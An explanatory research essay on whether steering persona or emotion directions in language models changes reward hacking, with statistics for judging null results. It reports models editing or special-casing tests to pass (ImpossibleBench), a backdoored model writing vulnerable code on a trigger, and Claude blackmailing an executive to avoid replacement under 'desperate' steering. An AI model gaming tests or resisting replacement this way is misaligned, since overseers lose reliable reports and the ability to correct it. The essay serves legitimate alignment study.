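# What null results from steering character traits can show about selection arguments

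## Reward hacking, trait directions and the selection argument

Reward hacking, also called specification gaming, is when an AI system scores well on a task's measure of success in a way its designers did not intend. When a language model writes software, the measure is usually a set of tests, and the model hacks it by making the tests pass without doing the work they are meant to check. Researchers disagree about the cause. Some think a model cheats because it has taken on a persona with bad traits, such as malice or carelessness (the character account). Others think training reinforces whatever strategy earns reward, so reward hacking will appear whatever the model's character (the selection argument). One way to test the two against each other is to turn down a character trait inside the model and measure whether it hacks less. If it hacks just as often, the selection argument looks stronger.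 How much stronger depends on the version of the argument, because its defenders make several different claims.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 a task in scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning. One test copied an object that held a Python class as a setting, and required the copy to hold a different class from the original, which correct code would never produce. The instructions told the agent to leave the tests alone and to stop if it met a faulty one. The agent deleted the word "not" from the test, which reversed the requirement, and added a comment saying that classes are singletons in Python and that what matters is that the copying worked. The comment is right about Python, so the agent had found the fault that it was supposed to report.

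The edit doesn't show why the model made it. The model might have a dishonest or over-eager character, or training might simply have strengthened its habit of getting tests to pass.

### ImpossibleBench

The case comes from a benchmark that makes such hacks easy to count and that several later steering experiments use. Zhong and colleagues took coding tasks from LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained algorithmic problems, and from SWE-bench, in which a model repairs real software projects with many files. They then used Claude Sonnet 4 to alter the tests so that they contradicted the task description. In the "one-off" version, a single expected value changes, so a test that should require f(2) = 4 requires f(2) = 5. In the "conflicting" version, the suite requires the model to pass both the original test and the altered one. The instructions give the description priority over the tests, so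 a model can pass only by violating the description, and its pass rate measures how often it cheats.

For the SWE-bench tasks, the team ran each altered test against the project's own correct fix and against an empty fix, and discarded the task if either passed. This removed 8.8% of the one-off alterations and 3.4% of the conflicting ones, leaving 349 tasks in each version. The team did not run this check on the LiveCodeBench tasks, of which there are 103 per version, because that benchmark has no standard solutions. By default, the agent can read and edit the tests, and it gets up to ten submissions with feedback on what failed.

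Cheating rates varied widely between tasks. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks, 54% of the conflicting ones and 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. The rates also depended on the prompt. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 both cheated more than 85% of the time with a loose prompt. A strict prompt that told the model to stop and explain the fault reduced the rate to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% when it could flag the task for a human and quit, but this option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

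A steering experiment on this benchmark needs an unsteered cheating rate high enough to fall, and 1% leaves little room for that. A few sentences of instruction can change the rate by ninety percentage points, so steered and unsteered runs must use identical prompts. Models cheat by rewriting tests, writing special cases for the test inputs, counting a function's calls so that it can answer differently the second time, or redefining equality so that a value equals anything. An intervention that moved a model from rewriting tests to writing special cases would leave the total rate unchanged, so the rate of each kind of cheating is worth recording too.

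The cheating rate counts outcomes regardless of motive. In one SWE-bench task, the described goal was to stop Django, a web framework, from using outdated setting names, but a faulty test required code to prefer the outdated name when both old and new were present. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that did this and cited backward compatibility. Zhong and colleagues leave open whether that was an excuse or a misunderstanding. If some counted hacks come from honest confusion, steering the model away from dishonesty will not remove them, whichever theory is correct.

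### How training strengthens a hack

Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a habit of this kind can take hold. The model attempts the same task several times, with some randomness so that the attempts differ. A scoring program, which for code is often just the test suite, gives each attempt a number, the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters so that attempts with above-average scores become more likely and the others less likely. In a common algorithm known as GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the weight on attempt i is, in its simplest form,

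A_i = r_i − mean(r)

where r_i is that attempt's reward and the mean runs over the whole group. Many versions also divide by the spread of the rewards, which changes nothing here.

Suppose a training task contains a faulty test. In three attempts, the model solves the task as described, fails the test and scores 0. In a fourth, it edits the test, the scoring program runs the edited version, and the attempt scores 1. Subtracting the mean score of 0.25 gives the hack a weight of +0.75 and each honest attempt a weight of −0.25. The update makes editing the test more likely and honest work on that task less likely. Over thousands of tasks, a model that hacked occasionally can come to do so regularly.

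The formula has no term for why the fourth attempt edited the test. When all four attempts are honest, every reward and every weight is 0, so the model learns nothing from them. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the model already does sometimes. Both limits affect what the selection argument can claim.

### Making and using a trait direction

For every token (a word or piece of a word), each layer of a language model computes a list of numbers called activations. We can treat this list as a point h in a space with thousands of dimensions, where many concepts correspond roughly to directions. A trait direction, or persona vector, is the direction for a lasting character trait.

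Chen and colleagues published a recipe for finding such directions in 2025, in their paper on persona vectors, and later groups have adapted it. A language model writes pairs of system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. One prompt in each pair encourages the trait and the other discourages it. The model under study answers questions under both, and a second model judges how strongly each answer shows the trait. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) applied the recipe to 240 traits with five pairs of prompts each, collected 2,400 responses on either side, scored them from 0 to 100, and kept only traits for which enough prompt pairs opened a gap of at least 50 points. The direction is then the difference between two averages:

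v = mean(h over responses with the trait) − mean(h over responses without it)

The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets share, such as the language or the range of topics, but leaves in any unintended differences between them. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) points out that contrasting prompts often differ in length, syntax and answer format as well as in the intended concept, so v may encode artifacts. For example, if the malicious answers happen to be shorter, the "malice" direction partly encodes brevity.

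Steering is the use of v to change behaviour. The basic rule, which appears in the same form in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026), is

h' = h + s·v

A positive s pushes the model towards the trait and a negative s pushes it away. The experimenter applies the rule at a chosen layer while the model writes. Some experiments instead limit how far the activations may extend along v, or remove that component. The model's parameters don't change, so stopping the addition of v restores the original model.

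A direction needs validation before anyone relies on it, and the usual minimum is modest. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026), which adapts the recipe of Chen and colleagues, used 40 questions per trait, with three sampled responses to each. It then steered one layer at a time with s = 2, had a judge score the text for the trait and for coherence, and picked the layer with the highest trait score among those with coherence of at least 50 on a 100-point scale.

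Chen and colleagues went further than that minimum. According to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), adding their vectors for "evil", sycophancy (flattery of the user) and a tendency to hallucinate produced the matching behaviour. System prompts, examples in the conversation and training data could each shift the model along the same vectors. The "evil" vector also broke down into finer, interpretable features, including psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories. So the vector does affect the model's behaviour, at least in conversation.

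In the mid-2026 80,000 Hours interview *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans, who directs the non-profit TruthfulAI and took part in the persona vectors work, describes the vector as a knob for increasing or decreasing a trait. He denies that it reveals how the model understands something as many-sided as evil. Steering too strongly produces gibberish, and even moderate steering may not match what the model would do by itself. A model steered towards politeness, for example, may behave differently from one that a user has asked to be polite. The validation questions are also mostly conversational, which matters for reward hacking because a vector that controls how malicious a chat answer sounds may or may not be active forty steps into a debugging session.

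### The character account

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic give the character account its fullest theoretical basis, the persona selection model. In pre-training, a language model learns to predict an enormous amount of text, and to do that well it has to simulate the people and fictional characters in it. Later training refines one of these characters, the Assistant, which is the one users talk to. The Assistant's traits, beliefs and goals largely determine what the system does.

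The theory explains why models that learn to insert security holes into code without telling the user also express hostility to humans in unrelated conversations. Writing such code is evidence about what sort of person the Assistant is, so training on it shifts the whole character. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter statement of the theory, applies this to reward hacking. When the company's researchers trained a Claude model to cheat on coding tasks, the model also sabotaged safety research and expressed a desire for world domination. When they explicitly asked for the cheating during training, the desire for world domination disappeared. On this account, cheating on request did not imply a malicious character, just as a child can play a bully in a school play without learning to be one.

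Some of the evidence comes from inside the models and concerns mediation, in which A affects C through B, so holding B fixed removes that part of the effect. Marks and colleagues cite Wang and colleagues, who found a feature for a "toxic persona" in versions of GPT-4o that bad training data had corrupted. Turning the feature up or down strengthened or weakened the misbehaviour. The feature also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, which suggests that the bad training drew on a character type the model had already learned instead of building a new one.

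This is good evidence, but much of it shows that training on cheating changes character. The character account of reward hacking also requires that character produces the cheating. The experiment in which models had permission to cheat is a problem for any simple version of that account, because those models cheated in training without becoming malicious, so malice can't be a precondition. A defender can answer that the cheating came from some other trait, perhaps obedience. That may well be right, but then an experiment that reduces malice and finds no change in cheating has tested only the role of malice.

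Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour personas explain. They set out a range of views. At one extreme, the underlying model is a neutral simulator and all goal-directed behaviour belongs to the characters. At the other, the model has alien goals of its own and uses the Assistant as a mask.

### The selection argument

Sceptics of personas base their argument on how models are trained. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* assumes for the sake of argument that the persona selection model is roughly true, then considers a model that reasons at length before answering. In the simplest case, the model generates an answer, writes "wait", generates a different one, repeats this a few times and picks the best. The mechanisms that do this have little to do with character. Reinforcement learning then strengthens whatever contributed to the chains of thought that scored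 well over whatever contributed to the bad ones. Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, has developed similar reasoning, which it calls the behavioral selection model.

The essay does allow a persona to influence both which answers come up and which one is chosen. In its example, a robot is heading for a coffee machine and a baby is in the way. A friendly persona would not think of kicking the baby aside, and would reject the idea if it did come up. Similarly, a coding agent with a scrupulous persona would either never consider editing the test or consider it and decline. But if editing the test is rewarded, training works against both tendencies.

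*RL creates split personas* argues that reinforcement learning gives a model no reason to keep a consistent persona except where consistency is useful, and that acting on whichever belief earns the most reward in a given situation may be easier to learn. If so, a model could be pleasant in conversation and unscrupulous in a graded coding task, and a trait direction taken from conversations might miss the unscrupulous behavior entirely.

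*models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade* reports on a model that took misaligned actions while its written reasoning showed no sign of a misaligned persona. The model also gave no misaligned answers on a subset of standard evaluations for broad misalignment. These results are evidence against a simple character account in which every hack comes with villainous talk. They are weaker evidence against a subtler account, because a trait can be present in the model's activations without showing in what it writes.

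The scope of the selection argument depends partly on whether reinforcement learning builds new mechanisms or reuses existing ones. It can build new ones, and Marks and colleagues cite networks that learned superhuman chess and Go from random starting values, with no human characters to draw on. But they argue that a language model already has simulated agents available, and that training tends to adapt existing mechanisms, as evolution made wings and flippers from the same forelimb. They are unsure whether this tendency will continue, and they expect that a massive increase in post-training would give models more opportunity to develop goal-directed behaviour that belongs to no persona.

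Evans takes an intermediate view. He told 80,000 Hours that he currently guesses models have little agency independent of personas, and that their sophisticated behaviour comes through the assistant character. In her written summary of his views, Qureshi, who interviewed him, adds in her own tentative wording that reward hacking may indicate that some motivation to maximise training reward is not fully integrated into the assistant persona. If so, trait steering could work well on flattery or malice but have little effect on reward hacking.

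An old objection is that such a motivation need not arise, because reward can shape a model without becoming what the model pursues. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, cite the well-known example of a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right. Similarly, a coding model that was often rewarded for hacks might have reward as its goal, or passing tests, or it might have only a set of habits and no goal. The objection is sound, but it applies only to versions of the selection argument that predict a goal. Training still strengthened a strategy that earned reward, which was running right.

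### Three claims under one name

The weakest reading of the selection argument is that training strengthens any internal process that leads to rewarded behaviour. This reinforcement claim describes how the algorithm works, and the example with four attempts nearly proves it. If anything, the claim is too cautious, because the update raises the probability of everything in the successful attempt, including parts that contributed nothing.

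The substitution claim, which is stronger, is that if one internal route to a rewarded hack is blocked, continued training will find another. This prediction can fail if the model doesn't at least occasionally happen on another route, because then the rewards don't vary and training has no signal to learn from.

The independence claim is that the finished model's reward hacking does not depend on its representations of character. The claim is true or false of a given set of parameters, however they came about.

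These claims are easy to confuse because one picture of training can suggest all of them, but one can be true while another is false. Imagine a model that takes on a corner-cutting manner in one attempt out of ten and a scrupulous one in the rest. On tasks with faulty tests, only the corner-cutting attempts edit the tests, so only they score, and after enough updates the corner-cutting manner dominates. Selection alone caused this change, and it selected a character. The reinforcement claim is true of this model, but the independence claim is false, because turning down the corner-cutting trait should reduce the hacking. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes a general version of this point. It treats motivations as the high-level features that a model uses to simulate personas, and notes that the reward function only evaluates the motivations that exploration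 reaches.

The substitution claim could hold for the same model. If developers kept the corner-cutting trait suppressed while still rewarding edited tests, the model might develop a scrupulous-sounding habit of "correcting" tests instead. The independence claim could also hold without the substitution claim. A model might hack through a narrow reflex unrelated to character but never develop a replacement if that reflex were removed.

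In an example from Marks and colleagues, the same behaviour could have two different causes. Suppose a model can play Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020, and developers train it to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to play an Alice who lies, or to switch to Bob, who really doesn't know, whenever the Olympics come up. Steering it away from dishonesty would stop the denials if Alice were lying, but not if the model were switching to Bob. The switch still depends on a persona, just not a dishonest one, so even a clear failure to change the behaviour would not show that character was irrelevant.

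Steering a finished model tests the independence claim directly. In this kind of mediation analysis, the experimenter suppresses a trait and estimates how much of the hacking depended on it. If a model hacks on 50 tasks out of 100, and on 20 once a trait is suppressed, about 30 hacks depended on that trait, provided that steering hasn't simply made the model worse at writing code. If it still hacks on 50, the result supports the independence claim, but only to the extent that the experimenter can rule out a wrong direction, traits that cover too little of the relevant character, compensation inside the model and too small a sample. The same result provides almost no support for the substitution claim, because the parameters are frozen and there is no reward or training that could produce another route to hacking. Testing that claim requires steering during reinforcement learning. Neither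 result is much evidence for or against the reinforcement claim, which is compatible with hacks that depend entirely on character and with hacks that don't involve it at all.

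## A null result worked through in numbers

Suppose a team builds a malice direction in the usual way and gives a coding model tasks with faulty tests. The model hacks in 40 of 100 runs without steering, and in 37 of another 100 runs with the malice direction subtracted throughout. These data support a much weaker conclusion than that malice plays no part in this model's reward hacking, which the team might infer and count in favour of the selection argument.

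### What 100 runs can rule out

Each set of runs gives only an estimate of the model's true hack rate, because the model's output is partly random and the team could have picked other tasks. The standard error measures how far off such an estimate typically is. For a rate p in n independent runs it is √(p(1 − p)/n), and for the difference between two separate sets of runs it is

SE = √(0.40 × 0.60/100 + 0.37 × 0.63/100) = 0.069

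or 6.9 percentage points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual 95% interval as the observed difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Here it runs from a fall of 16.5 points to a rise of 10.5. A true fall of 16 points would mean that 40% of the model's hacks depended on malice, and this experiment can't exclude that. It also can't exclude that subtracting malice makes the hacking somewhat worse.

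Medical statisticians have complained about this mistake for decades. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial of two treatments for bleeding veins. A calculation showed that the trial needed 1,800 patients, but the investigators enrolled 100, which gave them a 5% chance of detecting the difference they considered worthwhile. They concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points. Most trials of a treatment can also miss a real effect when each is too small. Only five of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack found a significant benefit, but pooling all 24 showed a 22% reduction in deaths.

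The chance that an experiment detects an effect of a given size, if the effect exists, is its power. At the conventional 5% significance level, the number of independent runs per arm (steered or unsteered) that gives 80% power is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For a fall from 40% to 30%, this comes to about 350 runs per arm. With 100 runs per arm, the power is only 32%, so if malice did account for a quarter of the hacking, the team would miss it about two times in three. Smaller effects need many more runs because the formula divides by the square of the difference. Detecting a fall from 40% to 35% takes nearly 1,500 runs per arm. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides a free Python library that does this calculation, so a team can check its design before running anything.

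The same arithmetic also applies to a finished experiment. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) takes 2.8 standard errors as the smallest effect that the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting. For the invented team, that is about 19 points, or nearly half of the hacking there was to remove.

### Repeated runs of one task

These figures assume independent runs. The runs would not be independent if the team got its 100 runs per arm by running ten tasks ten times each, because the model may hack some faulty tests every time and others never. The tenth run on a task that the model always hacks adds almost no information. A hundred runs of a single task would measure the effect of steering on that task quite well but would give little evidence about its effect on other tasks.

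*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, sets out the standard correction, which comes from the statistician Leslie Kish. Repetition inflates the variance by a factor of

1 + ρ(m − 1)

where m is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same task. With ten runs per task and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 5.5, so 100 runs are worth about 18 independent ones. The effect is large in real data too. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one. Statistical corrections for such clusters also tend to understate the error when there are fewer than about 50 of them, so ten tasks would be too few even for a careful analyst.

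Running the same tasks in both arms and comparing the results task by task cancels much of the variation caused by task difficulty. If the team had used 100 different tasks and the steered and unsteered results had a correlation of 0.5, its interval would narrow to between a fall of 12.5 points and a rise of 6.5. At that correlation, about 180 tasks would be enough to detect a ten-point fall, and ImpossibleBench has 349 SWE-bench tasks in each version. Extra runs per task still help a little. In one of Miller's examples, answering every question twice cuts the variance by a third, but no amount of repetition cuts it by more than two-thirds.

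A team can also steer at several strengths and look for a trend. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) has only 20 samples at each strength, so a lying rate of 35% has a 90% interval from 20% to 53%. But in one of its stories, the rank correlation between steering strength and lying rate is 0.89, a trend that a single comparison could easily have missed.

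### From "no effect found" to "no effect larger than X"

An equivalence test assumes that the true effect is at least as large as a margin the experimenter chooses, and checks whether the data contradict that assumption. The usual test starts by assuming no effect. The common version of the equivalence test uses two one-sided tests and treats the effect as negligible if the whole 90% interval lies inside the margin, as *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) explains in comparing model designs. The interval is 90% and not 95% because each one-sided test has its own 5% error rate.

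The invented team's 90% interval runs from a fall of 14.3 points to a rise of 8.3. The team can therefore say that it found no effect larger than about 14 points, which is informative but a weaker claim than "malice doesn't matter".

The team should choose the margin before seeing the data. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* notes that a margin chosen from the results only rules out larger effects and doesn't show that smaller ones are negligible. *Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence* (Altman and Bland, 2004) describes investigators who were looking for a 25% reduction in ear infections and declared an operation ineffective, although their confidence interval still included an absolute reduction of 18%.

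For reward hacking, the margin should depend on what the two sides would accept. A defender of the character account would probably be unhappy if malice explained at most five of the 40 points. Even if steering has no effect, an experiment would need about 1,650 independent runs per arm for an 80% chance of showing that malice explains no more than five points.

*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), a study of sycophancy, shows how to report confirmed nulls separately from unresolved results. One of its comparisons, on 196 items, met a margin of 4.5 points chosen in advance, and the data favoured no effect over an effect by about 12 to 1. This counts as a confirmed null. Another comparison had a bound of 15.2 points and counts as unresolved. The invented result is also unresolved by that standard.

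### Four other explanations

Suppose the team runs the larger experiment and gets a tight interval around zero. Several explanations could still reconcile that result with the character account, including a lack of data.

The team's steering direction may mostly encode something other than the trait, such as brevity, or may work only in conversation. It is also possible that the relevant variable is not a lasting trait. *Breaking Bad* (2026) found that steering along a direction for a task going badly had a strong effect on cheating compared with other vectors.

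Coverage is how much of the relevant character the steered directions capture. Even a perfect malice direction has poor coverage if the model cheats out of carelessness or eagerness to please. Steering ten traits one at a time would increase coverage, but ten tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of at least one false positive if they are independent. Chandrahas's library includes standard corrections for multiple testing.

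A model compensates when it reaches the same behaviour by another internal route after the intervention. Later layers might rebuild what steering removed, and some models do recover from steering partway through an answer. Compensation within a frozen model needs no further training, so it differs from what the substitution claim predicts.

The remaining explanation is too little data, which power calculations and equivalence tests address. They do nothing about the other three.

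A positive control helps with the wrong-direction problem by checking that the same intervention, at the same layer and strength and with the same sign, changes something it is known to affect. Checking that subtracting the malice direction makes chat answers nicer would be a weak control for a coding experiment. A better one would use a system prompt to make the coding model malicious, confirm that it starts sabotaging the user's files, and check that subtracting the direction stops the sabotage. Even this control wouldn't show that malice was the right trait to steer.

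### How far a null should move anyone

The likelihood ratio combines these considerations. It measures how many times more probable a result is under one hypothesis than under another. By Bayes' rule, multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the posterior odds.

Under the character account, the experiment detects a fall in hacking only if the direction is right, coverage suffices, the model doesn't compensate and the test has enough power. Suppose the chances are 0.7, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.8, each of them conditional on the ones before. Then

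P(fall detected) = 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.27

P(null) = 1 − 0.27 = 0.73

Under the character account, the probability of a null is 0.73. Under the independence claim it is 0.95, if the only exceptions are statistical flukes. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.73 = 1.3, so a person who started at even odds should move to 57% for the independence claim. If the team could raise each of the four chances to 0.95, the probability of a null under the character account would fall to 0.19. The ratio would then be about 5, and the same person should move to 84%.

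The four inputs are guesses, so it is worth seeing which of them matter.

| Case | Direction | Coverage | No compensation | Power | P(null) under character account | Likelihood ratio | Independence claim, from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting guesses | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 1.30 | 57% |
| 100 runs, true fall of ten points | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.89 | 1.06 | 52% |
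| Unlimited runs | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 1.43 | 59% |
| Better coverage | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 1.65 | 62% |
| All four at 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.34 | 2.76 | 73% |
| All four at 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.19 | 5.12 | 84% |

If the invented experiment was looking for a ten-point effect, it belongs in the second row and should change almost nobody's mind. More runs would help little. Even with unlimited data, the probability only reaches 59%, because the experiment would be precisely measuring the effect of an intervention that may be the wrong one. Improving coverage would help more, because coverage was the experiment's greatest weakness.

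The final probability also depends on the starting one. Someone who first gave the independence claim a 20% chance would move to about 25% with the original guesses, and to 56% with all four set to 0.95.

The calculation also makes simplifications that mostly matter little. It ignores flukes under the character account when steering has failed, and including them raises the ratio from 1.30 to 1.36. It reduces the data to "null" or "not null". If we instead use the actual three-point fall, and assume that malice accounts for ten points if steering works, the ratio is about 1.1, close to the second row.

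A more serious simplification is treating the two hypotheses as the only possibilities. Character might produce some of a model's hacks and a narrow coding habit the rest. The power of the test then depends on the share that character produces. Defenders of the character account can reconcile any null result with their view by assuming a small enough share, so it seems fair to ask them to state a number before the test.

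The 0.95 for the independence claim may also be too high, because steering can reduce hacking without affecting its cause. If steering with a malice direction happened to make the model give up sooner, the model would hack less even if malice played no part in hacking. If there is a 20% chance that hacking falls for unrelated reasons, the probability of a null under the independence claim is 0.80, and the ratio drops to 1.1.

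A null with a ratio this close to 1 is weak evidence, but it can still guide later experiments. Brewer's *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* discusses a similar problem in geology. On what he calls the probabilistic view, failing to find evidence counts against a hypothesis when finding it was highly expected, but in the study of the distant past it seldom is. Brewer argues that researchers can still appeal to missing evidence because doing so gives them a scaffold for investigating related, auxiliary hypotheses. That is a reasonable defence of running steering experiments that may well fail. After a null, the team can test whether the direction works in code or whether the model recovers, and those tests can make the next null stronger evidence. They don't raise the ratio of the null the team already has.

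### How often steering works

Published success rates give some basis for the 0.7. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) built directions for 67 behaviours in three open-weight models. A direction passed if steering along it significantly changed its own behaviour in the intended way in at least one of six kinds of prompt, and never significantly in the wrong way. On each of two models, 52 directions (78%) passed, and on the third, 47 (70%) passed. As a control, steering along random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 on a four-point scale.

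For reward hacking, 0.7 is probably too high. One of the six kinds of prompt was about coding, but its example asks for a fix to a short function, which is very different from a long session where the agent can edit the test suite. Ong and colleagues also found 22 to 33 significant side effects for each steered behaviour, mostly in how elaborate or terse the answers were. A terser agent might submit fewer attempts and hack less for that reason alone, so the worry about the 0.95 is realistic.

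In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, towards 50 behaviours, and GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 to 100. Personality traits averaged 90.8. Misaligned behaviours such as deception and manipulation, the group closest to malice, averaged 71.3. Imitations of public figures averaged 51.4, compared with 89.1 when the researchers told the same model whom to imitate. These averages don't show what fraction of directions worked, but they do suggest that traits are among the easier things to steer.

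Bas and Novak also found almost no correlation (−0.045) between how well steering worked and how far apart the examples for and against a trait lay, so a clean separation can't replace a positive control. Coherence was 49.3 under steering, compared with about 88 under prompting. A coding agent that incoherent would hack less because it could hardly do anything. They used one model and one layer, and they pushed traits up, whereas the invented team pushes one down. They cite earlier work that found models easier to push one way than the other, so a direction that reliably adds malice may still fail to remove it.

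### Published nulls

Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, report a null result with many of these problems. They studied the realization effect, the finding in gambling and investment that people take more risk after a loss that is still open than after one they have settled. They took 756 pairs of prompts that differed in whether an outcome was open or settled, and computed a direction in Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model, from the difference between its average activations on the two kinds of prompt. On new pairs, they could use the direction to identify the settled prompt 91% of the time.

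They then steered along it while the model chose a wager from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs. The median change was zero at every steering strength. The average wager rose by 7 to 15 francs, whether they steered towards "settled" or "open".

Walsh and Barkett think the most likely explanation is that the direction tracks whether an outcome is settled but isn't connected to the model's decision about how much to bet. They may be right, but their positive control is too weak to establish this. They asked the model to classify each situation as settled or open, a judgement that the direction should affect if it affects anything. Steering raised the share of "settled" answers only from 14.0% to 19.8%, and accuracy stayed near chance. The control also used a slightly different version of the direction, and some of its prompts contained the instructions twice. Because steering hardly changed the model's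 judgement of whether a loss was settled, the experiment can't show much about whether that judgement influences its bets.

They reply that if the steering had been too weak, reversing it should at least have reversed the effect. This isn't convincing, because steering that is too weak in one direction may also be too weak in the other. They acknowledge that they tried only one layer and one token position and gave no intervals for the steering results.

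Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, searched much more widely. They trained a tiny, three-million-parameter model on worked solutions to an arithmetic puzzle, including dead ends and backtracking. By the end of an attempt, a simple classifier reading the activations could rank a successful attempt above a failed one about 94% of the time. The team built directions by three methods and steered at many places in the network and different points in the solution. In one set of comparisons, no setting corrected more than 5 of 256 answers, and one that corrected 5 also made 4 correct answers wrong. Even a direction optimised to make correct answers more likely corrected 5 and spoiled 3, and another setting corrected 3 and spoiled 7.

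The 5-to-4 result is fairly precise because the researchers compared each problem with and without steering, and few answers changed. Its 95% interval runs from roughly 2 points worse to 3 points better. Steering also changed the length of the solutions and how often the model backtracked. A wrong layer or a small sample is therefore a poor explanation for the null result, but the model may still have a correctness signal that no single direction can capture.

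*One Axis, No Brake* (2026) is similarly thorough and adds an equivalence test. It examines whether steering models that go along with their peers can change harmful conformity by a different amount from beneficial conformity. The researchers set a margin of 0.05 in advance and repeated the experiment with a second, clearly different direction. In a larger model, the biggest gap at practical strengths was 0.07, which is above the original margin, so that model supports the null less firmly. A team steering for reward hacking could still copy most of this design.

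The closest published case to reward hacking is a small course project on a planted backdoor. Following Anthropic's earlier work on "sleeper agents", the project trained Llama 3.1 8B to write secure code normally and vulnerable code when a trigger word appeared. It then tested three steering directions, based on code, sentiment and the trigger word, each at three strengths, on 200 prompts with the trigger and 200 without. None significantly reduced the vulnerable code when the trigger was present. The weakest steering did almost nothing, and the strongest made the model incoherent.

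As a positive control, the project reversed two of the directions in an ordinary version of the model, which then wrote more vulnerable code. But that was a different model from the one with the backdoor, and a language model did the grading, so the method could still explain part of the null result. If the null is correct, the backdoor is a narrow response that doesn't depend on the model's general disposition to write good code.

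The bets in Gemma and the vulnerable code in Llama both resisted steering, but no reward had selected either behaviour. Llama's backdoor came from training the model to imitate example answers. Something like the independence claim could therefore be true of a behaviour for reasons unrelated to reinforcement learning. To attribute a reward hack's independence from character to selection by reward, an experimenter would also need to steer the model before reinforcement learning and find that the same trait affected the behaviour more then.

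## Hacking that follows a passing state instead of a trait

Steering with an accurate malice direction can leave reward hacking unchanged if the model hacks because of its situation. An agent that has just failed the same test twenty times has the same parameters as on its first attempt, and so the same lasting character, but its activations are different. Researchers can build a direction for such a passing condition (a state direction) in much the same way as for a trait. Two teams did so in 2026, and both changed how often a model hacked.

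### Desperate and calm directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) starts from a list of 171 emotion words. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories in which characters experience each emotion, fed the stories back through the model, and derived a direction for each emotion from the activations. To check that the directions responded to more than emotional vocabulary, they varied only the amount of Tylenol that the user in a prompt claimed to have taken. As the amount rose to dangerous levels, the "afraid" direction became more active and the "calm" direction less active.

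These directions mostly track whichever emotion matters for the current text. When Claude writes a story, they follow the character's emotions, and they may return to tracking the Assistant's when the story ends.

The researchers then gave Claude coding tasks whose tests it couldn't pass honestly. One required a function that sums a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. Claude's first solution was correct but too slow. It then noticed that all the test lists shared a mathematical property and wrote a shortcut that passed the tests but would not work on lists in general. Activation along the "desperate" direction rose after each failure, spiked when Claude considered cheating, and fell once the tests passed.

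That pattern could be a side effect of failing, so the team steered the model to check. Adding the "desperate" direction increased hacking across similar tasks, and adding the "calm" direction reduced it. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports that hacking rose from 5% to 70%. In a scenario where an early version of the model could blackmail an executive to avoid replacement, adding the "desperate" direction raised the blackmail rate from 22% to 72%, and steering the opposite way lowered it to 0%, according to *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026). Because this direction affects both blackmail and faked test results, it is unlikely to be a narrow coding habit.

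Claude's reasoning was sometimes composed and methodical even when the researchers had increased its cheating by adding "desperate". Subtracting "calm" increased cheating just as much, but Claude then wrote capitalised outbursts and asked itself whether it was supposed to cheat.

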